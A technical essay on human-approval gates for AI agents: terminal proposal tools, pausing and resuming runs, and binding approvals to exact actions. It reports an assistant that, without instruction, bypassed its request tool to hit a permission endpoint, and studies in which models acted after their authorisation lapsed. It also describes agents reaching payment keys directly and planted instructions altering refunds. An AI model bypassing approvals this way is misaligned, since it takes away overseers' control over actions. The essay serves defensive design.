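Developers can add checks that go beyond data types. The agent that writes database queries has a validator that requests the database's plan for each query, which reveals errors without running the query. The shop's validator could confirm that the order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed what remains to be refunded. It could also check that each quote appears in the text the tools returned. In Pydantic's example of this last check, an agent extracts payment terms from a contract. The model paraphrases one of two clauses, the validator finds no such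 sentence in the contract, and the model copies the clause exactly on its second attempt. The check is a plain text comparison, so it adds a model call only when a quote is wrong.

None of these checks catches the missed restocking fee. The model would propose €120 and quote the sentence about the 30-day window, which is on the page. As Pydantic points out, finding the quote shows that the text exists, not that it supports the statement. The harness could display each quote with the paragraph around it, where the reviewer might notice the fee. The developer could also program the fee into the validator, which is more reliable but means updating the code whenever the shop changes its policy.

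### When one reply mixes a read with an exit

Nothing prevents a model from calling `fetch_url` on the policy page and `propose_refund` in the same reply. The harness then has a finished proposal and an unfinished read. Pydantic AI has three settings for this, which it calls end strategies:

| Strategy | Exit calls in the reply | Other tools, if an exit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| `graceful` | Run in order until one succeeds | Run |
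| `early` | Run in order until one succeeds | Skipped |
| `exhaustive` | All run, and the first valid one counts | Run |

If every exit call in the reply fails, all three strategies run the other tools and continue the loop. Pydantic listed `early` as the default in June 2026 but has since changed it to `graceful`.

Under `early`, the harness never fetches the policy page. Under `graceful`, it fetches the page, but the run ends without the model seeing the result. Either way, the model decided on the refund without reading the policy. Under `graceful` and `exhaustive`, if the read fails and the tool asks for a retry, the framework discards the proposal and sends the error to the model, because the proposal may have depended on the failed call. A premature proposal still goes through if the fetch succeeds. With streaming, the proposal goes through even if the fetch fails, because the framework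 commits to the first matching output as soon as it arrives.

For the shop, I would rather the harness reject any terminal tool call made alongside a read call and tell the model to wait for the read's result. Requiring the model to quote evidence has a similar effect, since a model that hasn't yet seen the policy has nothing to quote from it.

The strategies matter more if the agent also has tools that write. Suppose the shop left `issue_refund` available next to `propose_refund`, and the model called both in one reply. `graceful` would pay the refund and also return a proposal to pay it. `early` would skip the payment, but only if `propose_refund` succeeded. If every ordinary tool only reads, the worst outcome of either strategy is an unnecessary read.

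### Plan mode

Plan mode, in which a coding agent may explore but not edit, applies the same design to larger tasks. In Claude Code, the model ends the exploration by calling the `ExitPlanMode` tool, which presents a plan for the user to approve. If the user rejects the plan, the agent stays in plan mode and can revise it.

The parts of the plan match the fields of a refund proposal. The target is a set of files, the current state is what the agent found in them, and the change is a list of intended edits. A user who asks for a new login method may see in the plan that the agent would replace the whole user database, and can object before it changes anything.

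A plan differs from a refund proposal in two important ways. First, a plan is prose, so the harness can't check it as it checks an order number, and the plan doesn't contain the exact edits, which the agent works out later. Second, approving a refund proposal authorises one payment, whereas approving a plan lets the agent start editing, perhaps without asking again before it changes files in the project. Departing from the plan doesn't necessarily trigger another request for approval.

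The other difference is that the call ends only the planning phase. After approval, the agent continues in the same conversation, with what it learned while exploring, and sees the result of every edit. By the definitions used here, `ExitPlanMode` is closer to an approval gate than to a terminal tool, although the user sees roughly the same thing with either: the agent reads for a while and then makes a request.

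### Stopping before the evidence is in

An agent can propose too early even when it makes one call at a time. It may read the customer's message, skip the policy page and go straight to the exit. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a harness that doesn't let an agent finish until it has traced each part of its answer to something a tool returned. Liu calls the method Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). It works as follows:

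1. Before the run, a trusted contract lists the items the answer must contain, which entities and dates the evidence has to cover, and which calculations are allowed. The agent can't edit it.
2. During the run, the harness keeps a ledger with a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records the tool, fingerprints of its arguments and response, whether the call succeeded, and what it covered.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each item, this gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.
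4. Ordinary code checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, that no required item is missing, and that the receipts are valid and cover the right things. It then repeats the calculations. If any check fails, the loop continues and the agent gets the reasons.

The evidence field in the refund proposal is a weak version of this, since it shows where a sentence came from but can't be used to recompute the €108.

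Liu's main experiment used 24 generated tasks that asked for facts from simulated data, such as a lookup, a total, a ranking or a comparison over time. Each task started from two checkpoints, one where the agent already had all the evidence and one where it was missing something it could still get. Four stopping policies ran from each checkpoint with three random seeds, for 576 runs in total. The policies were a critic from an existing agent's code, which accepts several signs of completion with little checking; the same critic inside its original controller, which can attempt recovery once; an LLM that read the whole record of the run; and ECT. Each policy was limited to four decisions and three extra tool calls.

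The main analysis leaves out two tasks that Liu used to test what happens when the evidence itself can't be trusted. For the other 22, the results were:

| Stopping policy | Stopped too early, of 66 incomplete cases | Refused to stop, of 66 complete cases | Supported answers, of all 132 | Average decision turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
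| LLM reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The LLM avoided many early stops, but it also held back about a third of the answers that were ready. ECT avoided all early stops without this drawback. Its lead over the controller in supported answers, 97 to 92, is too small to show that it finishes more tasks. Liu set out to show only that ECT was no more than ten percentage points worse than the controller, and the results support that.

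ECT used on average 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens, 2.34 more seconds and about a quarter of a US cent more per run than the controller. This would be negligible for a refund, but less so for an agent that handles millions of small requests. In 35 of the 132 runs, ECT had no supported answer when the budget ran out, and a shop would need `hand_to_person` for these.

In a separate test, Liu planted eight kinds of fault in each of 36 tasks, such as a receipt for the wrong entity or a value altered after retrieval. ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty cases, and the critic accepted 252. Liu designed these faults to match what ECT checks, which makes the result less impressive. The main experiment included three other kinds of fault. On those, ECT stopped too early in none of 18 runs and the controller did so in 6, which is encouraging but rests on few cases.

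The tasks were synthetic, and Liu tested only one model stack, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer models or real work. A more lasting limitation is that someone still has to know what the agent should look up and write it into the contract. If the shop's contract required the price and the purchase date but didn't mention the restocking fee, ECT would still certify a €120 refund, because every required receipt would be in order.

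### Changes that depend on each other

Because the run ends with the proposal, the agent never receives the result of its action. This matters little for a single refund, but it matters a lot when one change depends on the result of another.

Suppose the customer wants to exchange her headphones for a different pair and use the refund as store credit. The new order needs a credit code, which doesn't exist until the shop has issued the refund. The first run proposes the refund and ends. A person approves it, the shop's software issues the credit, and a second run starts with the code and proposes the order. If the new headphones have sold out by then, the customer has to choose again, which requires a third run. The harness has to pass along the messages from the earlier runs or let the agent read everything again. The reviewer gets two or three requests for a single exchange.

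Putting several changes in one proposal can avoid some of this. The agent could propose the refund and the order together, with "the credit from step 1" in place of the code. This works when the results are predictable, but the reviewer approves the second step before anyone knows how the first one turned out. The program that carries out the proposal must be written to stop if the refund fails.

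An agent fixing a bug may edit a file, run the tests, read the error and edit the file again dozens of times, with each edit depending on the last error message. If every edit were a proposal that ended the run, the agent would be impractical. In plan mode, the agent avoids this by asking for approval once, before it starts editing. Frameworks also let the harness hold a call until a reviewer has decided, then resume the same run so that the model gets the result.

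## Pausing a run for approval and resuming it

With an approval gate, the shop's agent gets the real `issue_refund` tool, and the harness holds each call until a reviewer decides. In the headphones exchange, the approved call would return the credit code, which the model could use in its next call to place the new order.

The loop needs a place to keep calls that are waiting, and a way to start again:

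```
def loop(messages):
    for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
        reply = model(messages, tool_descriptions)
        messages.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        pending = []
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            if needs_approval(call):
                pending.append(call)                  # hold it
            else:
                messages.append(execute(call))
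        if pending:
            return Paused(messages, pending)          # store this and ask
    return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

def resume(paused, decisions):
    for call in paused.pending:
        decision = decisions[call.id]
        if decision.approved:
            paused.messages.append(execute(call))
        else:
            paused.messages.append("Denied: " + decision.reason)
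    return loop(paused.messages)
```

### Four steps in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses the example of a `cancel_order` tool that always needs approval. A user asks the agent to cancel order 123, the model calls the tool, and the following happens:

1. The library records an interruption instead of running the tool.
2. The run returns its interruptions together with a resumable state.
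3. The application approves or rejects each interruption.
4. The application passes the state back to the library, which continues the same run instead of starting a new user turn.

These steps stay the same when the call comes from another agent. Suppose the support agent can call a billing agent as a tool, and the billing agent calls `issue_refund`. According to OpenAI's guide *Human-in-the-Loop*, the interruption appears on the support agent's run. The application records the decision in the support agent's state and resumes that agent, and the billing agent continues from where it stopped. The developer can also require approval for the call to the billing agent. The reviewer may then get two requests, because approving that call doesn't approve the refund.

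### Three changes in one reply

The example in Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* has two tools and one protected file. Slightly shortened, the tools look like this:

```python
PROTECTED = {".env"}

@agent.tool
def update_file(ctx, path, content):
    if path in PROTECTED and not ctx.tool_call_approved:
        raise ApprovalRequired                # hold this call
    return f"{path} updated"

@agent.tool_plain(requires_approval=True)     # hold every call
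def delete_file(path):
    return f"{path} deleted"
```

The user asks the agent to delete `__init__.py`, write "Hello, world!" to `README.md` and clear `.env`. The model requests all three changes in one reply, and the framework treats each call separately:

| Call, in the model's order | Before the pause | Decision | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `__init__.py` | Held, because this tool always needs approval | Refused | "Deleting files is not allowed" |
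| Update `README.md` | Runs at once | None, because nobody is asked | Confirmation of the update |
| Clear `.env` | The function starts, finds a protected file and stops | Approved | Confirmation of the update |

The run then returns a `DeferredToolRequests` object instead of text. Its list of approvals contains the change to `.env` and the deletion, each with the tool's name, arguments and a call ID. The example also attaches the reason "protected" to the `.env` call, which an interface could show to the reviewer. The `README.md` call isn't on the list.

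A few lines of code, standing in for a person, go through the list, approve every update, refuse every deletion and store each decision under its call ID. The program then calls the agent again with the earlier messages, the decisions and a new request to back up `README.md`. The framework runs `update_file` for `.env` a second time with `tool_call_approved` set to true, so the function gets past its check.

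The model receives the two late results along with the new request. It creates `README.md.bak`, which needs no approval, and finishes with a summary that includes the refused deletion. Pydantic counts this as two runs, but the model's input is one continuous conversation.

The example's functions only return messages, but real ones would have overwritten `README.md` before the program asked for a decision. The model fills `README.md.bak` with "Hello, world!", the text it has just written, so the backup doesn't preserve the file's earlier contents. A reviewer who had seen all three changes together could have asked for the backup to be made first.

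A pause therefore holds back individual calls, and the rest of the plan can take effect before anyone has reviewed it. This is harmless when the changes are independent. But suppose the shop's agent has an ungated `send_email` tool, and the model calls it in the same reply as `issue_refund` to tell the customer that €120 is on its way. The email goes out immediately, so if the reviewer then refuses the refund, the customer has already been promised money that won't arrive.

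### Holding the whole reply

Some harnesses avoid this by holding every call in the reply. Netresearch's extension checks the whole reply before running any calls, and if any call needs approval, it holds them all. The reviewer then has to approve or refuse them together. Strands Agents lets the developer choose, with one hook that can pause a single call and another that can pause the whole batch before any of it runs.

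LangChain's guide *Human-in-the-Loop* describes a default "batched" mode, which pauses the run after the model has replied but before any tool runs. The reviewer then decides separately on each call that needs approval. In the newer "per-call" mode, calls that don't need approval run at once, and each of the others waits for its own decision. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. If refunds need approval and emails don't, an agent that relied on the old default could then start sending emails before the reviewer has decided on a refund.

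Reviewers can also cause partial effects by approving some changes and refusing others. In OpenAI's library, they can decide some calls now and leave the rest for later, and the decided calls go ahead in the meantime.

Holding the whole reply doesn't help if the model sent the email one step earlier. To prevent this, the developer has to require approval for the email as well, or have the agent put all the changes into one proposal. At a minimum, the reviewer should know what has already happened. The Python library of the French AI company Mistral returns the results of tools that ran before the pause in a field called `executed_results`. Mistral's guide *Human-in-the-Loop* tells developers to pass these results back to the model on resumption, and a review screen could show them too.

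### What the model sees after the decision

An approved call looks the same as one that needed no approval. For example, Pydantic's log shows the approved change to `.env` in the same form as the change to `README.md`, which didn't need approval.

If the reviewer refuses, the harness writes the tool result itself. Vercel's *Tool approvals* describes a tool output marked as denied, with an optional reason, and OpenAI's library sends default text if the reviewer gives no message. A good reason includes what the model should do next. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the model tries to delete some files, and the denial message says that the user would like them compressed into an archive instead.

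In the shop, the reviewer might refuse the €120 refund with the message "deduct the 10% restocking fee". The model can then call `issue_refund` again for €108, which causes a second pause. If the message were only "denied", the model might tell the customer that she isn't entitled to a refund, or look for another way to pay her. An automatic reviewer may also need a limit on consecutive refusals, after which a person steps in.

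All of this assumes that a refused call doesn't run, which is easy to test without a real LLM. The agent framework Agno has a public test in which a scripted stand-in for the model always asks to publish a report. The test first rejects the request and checks that the list of published reports is still empty. It then approves the request in a new run and checks that the list contains exactly one report.

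LangChain's `respond` option also lets a reviewer answer in place of the tool. It is meant for tools that ask the user a question, and the model treats the answer as a successful result. A reviewer who used it to answer an `issue_refund` call with "not until we've seen the receipt" would stop the payment, but the framework would tell the model that the call had succeeded. LangChain warns against using `respond` to refuse calls with side effects.

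Finally, the reviewer can change the arguments and approve the new version, for example by lowering €120 to €108. Anthropic's library runs the edited call and returns the result without telling the model about the edit. If the result only reads "refund paid", the model will probably tell the customer that she is getting €120. By default, LangChain adds a note that a human reviewer replaced the call. Its guide still advises small edits, because after a large one the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool again. The tool's author can help by making the tool return what it did, as in "refunded €108 for order 4417".

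### Storing a paused run

When the reviewer is at the screen, the harness can wait for an answer. Anthropic says the approval callback in its library can stay pending indefinitely. Waiting several days this way is fragile, because the process may restart. Pydantic's *Handle Deferred Tool Calls* describes a wait inside the process that is lost on a restart, along with the run. A later approval then raises an error, so a customer waiting for a payment doesn't get it until someone starts again.

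The safer choice is to write the paused run to storage and let the process end. Netresearch added a `suspended_state` column to its table of agent runs, which holds the conversation up to the model's last reply, the pending calls, and the step and token counts. Saving the counts lets the final totals cover the whole run. The pseudocode above doesn't save them, so its step limit resets after every pause. Netresearch clears the column once the run is settled, because the conversation includes the prompts.

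OpenAI's library can convert a paused run's state into a string to store in a database. The string includes the application's own context as well as the approvals, so OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in that context. The agent's prompt or tools may also change before the reviewer answers. OpenAI's Python guide, *Human-in-the-Loop*, recommends storing a version marker with the state so that the program can resume the run with matching code.

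Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a service for much longer waits. The developer writes the task as a workflow, a sequence of steps whose progress Cloudflare stores, and one step waits for approval. In the example, the workflow checks an expense claim, waits up to seven days for someone to approve it, and then processes it. A workflow can wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running.

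A server can also pause a run without storing anything. TanStack's *Approval flow processing*, part of the documentation for a set of JavaScript libraries, describes a design in which the browser sends the full message history back with the decision, and the server rebuilds the paused call from it. This is simple to run, but the server needs a way to check that the rebuilt call is the one the reviewer approved.

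Claude Code has a partial solution for programs that run it without a user present. A hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call, can return "defer". Claude Code then exits, and the calling program can resume the saved session later. By default, the session stays on disk for 30 days. Anthropic notes that deferring works only if the model made a single tool call in that reply. If it made several, Claude Code ignores the "defer" and puts the call through its normal permission checks, so a hook that must always stop the call should deny it instead.

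### Code that runs again on resumption

A stored run doesn't always resume at the line where it stopped. In LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents out of connected steps called nodes, a developer pauses a run by calling `interrupt()` inside a node. When the answer arrives, LangChain explains, the library restarts the node from the beginning, and `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of pausing. Everything above that line runs twice:

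```python
def refund_node(state):
    send_email("We're looking into your refund")   # sent twice
    if interrupt("Refund €108 for order 4417?"):
        issue_refund(4417, 10800)                  # paid once
```

The simplest fix is to put side effects after the interrupt or in a node of their own. Any side effect that has to come before the interrupt should be idempotent. The Pydantic example has a milder form of the same problem, because `update_file` runs twice. The first run triggers the approval request and the second follows approval, so any side effect placed above the check would happen twice.

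Restarting can also attach an answer to the wrong question. If a node contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to them by position. For example, a node might ask whether to refund an order and then whether to close the customer's account, but skip the refund question if the order has already been refunded. If a reviewer approves the refund and a colleague pays it before the node restarts, the node skips the first question and the reviewer's yes becomes approval to close the account. LangChain tells developers not to skip interrupts conditionally.

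The rule that decides which calls need approval can give a different result when a paused run resumes. LangChain's approval middleware accepts a function that makes this decision, and runs it again on resumption. If the function no longer requires review, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. For example, a shop that opens at 9:00 might require approval for refunds only outside office hours. If a request comes in at 8:55 and the reviewer rejects it at 9:05, the shop still pays the refund because the office is now open. The function should therefore depend only on things that can't change during the wait, such as the refund amount.

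In per-call mode, a tool can also run twice if the application sends several answers together and one of them is invalid. The tools for the other answers can run while their requests still appear as pending, so answering those requests again repeats the calls. LangChain advises checking the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a program that calls tools, also reruns the program from the beginning after an approval. But it logs completed calls and reuses their recorded results, so only the approved call and those after it run on the second pass.

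Prices, stock and policy can change during the pause, so LangChain recommends reading them again after a long wait, just before taking the action.

### Requests nobody answers

By default, LangGraph waits indefinitely for approval, which protects the shop's money but leaves the customer without a reply. A developer who adds a timeout has to decide what the run should do if no reviewer responds.

If the time limit for a decision runs out in Pydantic AI, the framework denies every pending approval, tells the model that no decision arrived, and continues the run so the model can explain the delay to the customer. OpenAI similarly advises that a cybersecurity agent's action shouldn't go ahead if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

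If a Claude Code hook script that checks tool calls times out, Claude Code by default discards its output and continues with the normal permission checks. A call covered by one of the user's allow rules will then run, even if the script would have blocked it. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call, and offers a setting, `onFailure: "block"`, that makes a timeout stop the call.

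Cloudflare leaves it to the developer's code to decide what happens when an approval request times out. Its example for timeouts checks whether the answer is empty and, if so, reports the problem and stops. The expense example on the same page has a seven-day limit but no such check. If a timeout returns an empty answer, code copied from that example would process expenses that nobody had approved. Cloudflare also shows how to avoid reaching the limit by sending a reminder after four hours and a message to a manager after 24.

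A request can also lapse when the conversation moves on. If the customer writes again while her refund is awaiting approval, the model would have to answer with an unfinished tool call in its history. The backend platform Convex treats such a history as broken. According to *Tool Approval*, Convex automatically denies the unanswered request when an unrelated reply begins and tells the model why. A customer who writes "any news?" could therefore cancel her own refund request, and the agent would have to make it again.

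### Ending the run or pausing it

In the terminal design, the agent's harness never needs the ability to pay, because separate software can issue the refund after reading the proposal. With a paused call, the harness has a working `issue_refund` function from the start, so a mistake in the gate, such as in the rule about office hours, can send money without approval.

Pausing lets the agent learn the outcome, but it doesn't reduce the number of approval requests. The headphones exchange needs two approvals in either design. A coding agent that had to ask before each of 30 edits would pause up to 30 times. OpenAI's library lets the reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run, which removes both the later pauses and the later reviews for that tool. If a reviewer did this for `issue_refund` after seeing a correct €108 refund, the next refund in that run would go through whatever its amount.

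| | Terminal proposal | Paused call |
|---|---|---|
| Who can carry out the action | Separate software that receives the proposal | The agent's own harness, once the reviewer approves |
| Whether the agent learns the outcome | No, unless a later run receives it | Yes, as a result or a denial, though it may not learn of an edit |
| Partial effects before review | None, if all the other tools only read | Possible, through ungated calls in the same reply or earlier steps |
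| Interruptions per task | One for each run, so a chain of dependent changes takes several runs | One for each gated call or each reply that contains one, all within the same run |
| Suitable tasks | A single change that makes sense on its own, such as a refund or an account closure | Tasks with a few risky steps whose results the agent needs, such as an exchange or a software release |

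## Binding an approval to the action that runs

When a reviewer approves a payment, the approval is recorded in one system and the payment happens in another, sometimes days later. In between, the agent might pay by another route, the amount might change, a colleague might refund the same order, or a retry might send the money twice. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects nothing unless it is bound to the exact action that runs and a compromised agent cannot produce it.

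### Who holds the key

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops enterprise AI products, recalls testing a company assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Without being told to, and with no attacker involved, the assistant skipped its request tool within seconds and tried the permission endpoint, the address where the application accepts changes to access rights.

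One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but the shop's agent could do the same. If the agent process holds the payment provider's key, perhaps in a file that a shell command can read, the model can skip `propose_refund` and write a command that calls the provider directly. A proposal tool therefore restricts the agent only if the key that authorises the action stays outside the agent process, in a component that checks for approval before using it. This arrangement is called credential confinement.

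Before agents, the two usually came together. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that the person who approved a merge on GitHub, which adds a code change to a project, typically also held the session token that authorised it. An agent process may hold the merge credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, and the merge can then go ahead without them. The paper describes three ways to confine a credential:

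- **A narrow token.** The system issues a short-lived token for one action in one run, and only the component that checks approvals holds it.
- **A network rule.** The agent can't reach the payment or merge address. A proxy forwards the call after it has checked the approval.
- **A sandbox.** The agent's tools have no access to the credential and can only submit a request.

All three fail if the agent has even one other way to perform the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands with access to the user's credentials, so an approval prompt alone doesn't confine the agent.

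In Vuppala's design, the assistant's connection can only check access, and a separate provisioning service can change it. Once the approver agrees, this service takes the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow's record and ignores whatever the agent writes. It also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. The application must be able to tell the assistant from an administrator, which it can't do if the assistant logs in with a shared admin account.

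GitHub's Agentic Workflows use the same separation for agents that run inside GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in an action runs in one trust domain by default, so a rogue agent could read authentication secrets. GitHub therefore gives the agent's job read-only permissions. To open an issue or propose a code change, the agent writes a structured request, and separate jobs with write permission carry it out after the agent has finished. This is the terminal design, with the write credentials held in another process. However, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that review depends on the configuration, and some configurations merge code automatically. Keeping these credentials from the agent makes an approval check possible, but the component that holds them still has to perform the check.

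The approval needs the same protection as the key. If the agent asks for a "yes" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can approve the action. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner, confirmed it twice. For risky actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as one made with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the person's own device.

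### When the approved call isn't the call that runs

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products in use. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, although nothing had changed between the two. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, for example after a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter.

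Kodathala and colleagues looked for the same weakness in agent frameworks. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure, three tied the approval to the exact call, one did so partly, and four didn't. OpenAI's library rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments the stored conversation contains when the run resumes, so anyone who can change that conversation can turn an approved payment into a different one. Pydantic AI runs the arguments in the message history that the calling program supplies.

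These results are for the default mechanisms. An operator can close much of the gap by resuming runs only from its own trusted server, but the gap remains if the browser is allowed to send the history back.

The usual remedy is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. The harness stores the hash of the approved call and compares it with the hash of the call about to run. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works this way, and Kodathala and colleagues found it the strongest outside design they tested. A changed call failed the comparison, and each approval worked only once.

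### Four conditions before the payment

Guarded Commits combines the hash with confinement and a record of how the run got to the action. Its central component, the commit adapter, is the only part that holds the credential. Approvals and the evidence the reviewer saw go into an append-only ledger, which programs can add to but can't edit. At the start of each transaction, a transaction manager that the agent can't control fixes the version of the approval policy and the state of the ledger.

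The adapter carries out the action only if four conditions hold:

1. **There is an approval on the executed path.** A plan states which kind of approval each route to the action requires. A shop might ask for a support lead on ordinary refunds and a manager on late ones. The adapter compares the plan with a record of the steps the run took, which comes from the runtime or from signed events and never from the model. A support lead's approval doesn't cover a run that took the late route.
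2. **The policy version and ledger state match.** The reviewer, or whatever else made the decision, must have worked under the versions that the transaction manager fixed at the start.
3. **The artifact is the same.** The hash of the thing about to run must equal the hash in the approval. If the reviewer edited it, for example by lowering €120 to €108, the approval contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
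4. **Any reuse or automation is valid.** A past decision can stand in for a new one if the policy version is the same, the context is equivalent and the earlier reviewer's credentials still suffice. The system writes a new record that points back to the original decision. An automation rule counts only if the checks it declares have passed.

For the shop, a simplified adapter could look like this:

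```python
def commit(refund, approval, run):
    if not run.path_has_required(approval):
        return "refused: no suitable approval on this path"
    if approval.versions != run.versions:          # policy and ledger
        return "refused: approval from another version"
    if sha256(canonical(refund)) != approval.refund_hash:
        return "refused: not the approved refund"
    if approval.is_reused_or_automatic and not still_valid(approval):
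        return "refused: reuse or rule does not apply"
    return payments.refund(refund, idempotency_key=sha256(approval))
```

Suppose a reviewer approves a refund of 40 dollars. `canonical` writes the order number, amount, currency and destination in a fixed format, and `sha256`, a standard hash function, turns that text into the fingerprint stored in the approval. Before the payment, the amount in the request changes to 400 dollars, perhaps because the model added a zero when the run resumed or followed an instruction planted in the customer's message. The adapter hashes the new request, finds that the result doesn't match the approved fingerprint, and refuses the request without contacting the payment provider. The request then needs a fresh review.

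The comparison protects only the fields that go into the hash. If the shop left out the destination, the agent could send the 40 dollars to a different card and the hashes would still match. Number formatting can also break the comparison. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimal numbers in Microsoft's toolkit would hash differently in a checking program written in another language. That program would reject a valid approval, which is safe but annoying. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids this.

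Their own gateway runs the call itself, using the copy it stored when it asked for approval, so the agent cannot change the call afterward. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway returns an error.

Neither method shows that the reviewer's decision was right, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge of their own design.

### The evidence for Guarded Commits

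Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the program that checks whether a plan has approvals in the right places, using 999 synthetic plans with 333 different branching structures. Some plans were sound, and others had one of three injected faults: a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval, or an approval that covered only some of the routes. The checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. Because the same team wrote the plans, the faults and the checker, this tests whether the code does what it should, but gives little idea of how the system would fare against someone trying to get around it.

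They then replayed 271,035 recorded human decisions from public datasets: reviews of agent-written code changes on GitHub, machine translations that people edited before publishing them through Wikimedia's translation tool, and suggestions that writers accepted, edited or rejected. They measured how many reviews the system could have skipped and how often the outcome would have differed from the person's decision. The replay went through the records in date order and reused only earlier decisions. For the translation set, it used the order in the data file instead of dates.

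| | Code review | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reuse only: reviews avoided | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reuse only: disagreement, all decisions | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reuse and rules: reviews avoided | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Reuse and rules: disagreement, all decisions | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Disagreement among the avoided reviews | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

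The writing data had no automation rule, so its figures don't change. For code, the rule let through changes that touched only documentation, and it worked well. For translation, the rule skipped short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terms and structure. People had changed roughly 63% of the additional passages it skipped, often to smooth the wording or move phrases around. The ledger records which rule made each decision, so the team could trace the extra disagreement to the translation rule.

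The definition of an equivalent context probably explains much of the rest. For code, the system requires an exact match on the change itself, after tidying the format. For translation, it compares the source passage and language pair, and for writing, the preceding text and prompt template. Neither comparison includes the text the person judged, so a verdict on one suggestion could carry over to a different suggestion at the same point. A shop that wanted to reuse refund approvals would also have to choose what to compare. Including the order number would leave almost no matches, while omitting it would turn one approval into a standing rule for other orders.

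Disagreement doesn't always mean error, since two careful translators also differ. The evidence has larger gaps. The researchers didn't compare the design with any deployed approval system, such as GitHub's merge protections. The public data contain no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers tested the fourth condition's credential check only on invented ones. The avoided reviews show how often contexts recur, but not that reuse would have been valid. No one tested whether a real agent could access the credential.

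### Approvals that go stale

A hash can't detect a change outside the request, such as a colleague refunding the same order by hand. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice payment that is approved before the company blocks the vendor. It proposes tying the approval to the state of the task as well as to the action, so that blocking the vendor invalidates the approval.

Guarded Commits is weaker here because its second condition compares the approval with the policy version fixed at the start of the transaction. By itself, that condition wouldn't detect that the shop had tightened its rules since then. Santos-Grueiro instead requires the approval and every fact it depends on to be current when the change takes effect. The service that makes the change has to check them and make the change in one indivisible step, since otherwise something could change between the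 check and the payment.

Checking each fact separately isn't enough either. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again, then withdraws that second approval. The approval for version 7 is still live. If a service checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether an approval names the current version, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires all the facts to belong to the same approval.

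Agents rarely catch such changes on their own. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then changed a fact the approval depended on. When nothing alerted the models, all five usually completed the task without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

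In a further test, those three stronger models fixed bugs and published the result, but the permission to publish to production was revoked without notice. A service that checked only the code version accepted all 12 changes that had lost permission, while one that rechecked the permission accepted none. In 11 of 12 such cases, the agents then published to a staging site, which had its own approval and which the instructions named as the fallback. Rechecking the permission added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

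A time limit on approvals guards against changes that nobody thought to check for. The shop may give reviewers days to answer, but an approval should expire soon after it is given. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, argues that a five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than one that stays with a user all afternoon. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, also calls for a limited window that doesn't disrupt normal use.

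Each approval should also work only once, and the component with the key has to record when it is used. In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, that record was part of the saved run, so restoring an earlier copy of the run made the approval valid again and the action ran twice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps the approval rules and the ledger where the agent can't write to them, ties each approval to the exact bytes of the file it covers, and has the executor check again just before it acts.

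### When a payment fails halfway

Single-use approvals create a problem for retries. If the connection drops after the adapter sends a refund, the adapter can't tell whether the refund went through. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, and if it tries again, she may be paid twice.

An idempotency key solves this if the payment provider supports one. The adapter attaches a unique label to the request, and if the provider receives the same label again, it doesn't pay a second time. In Vuppala's access system, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates no second request.

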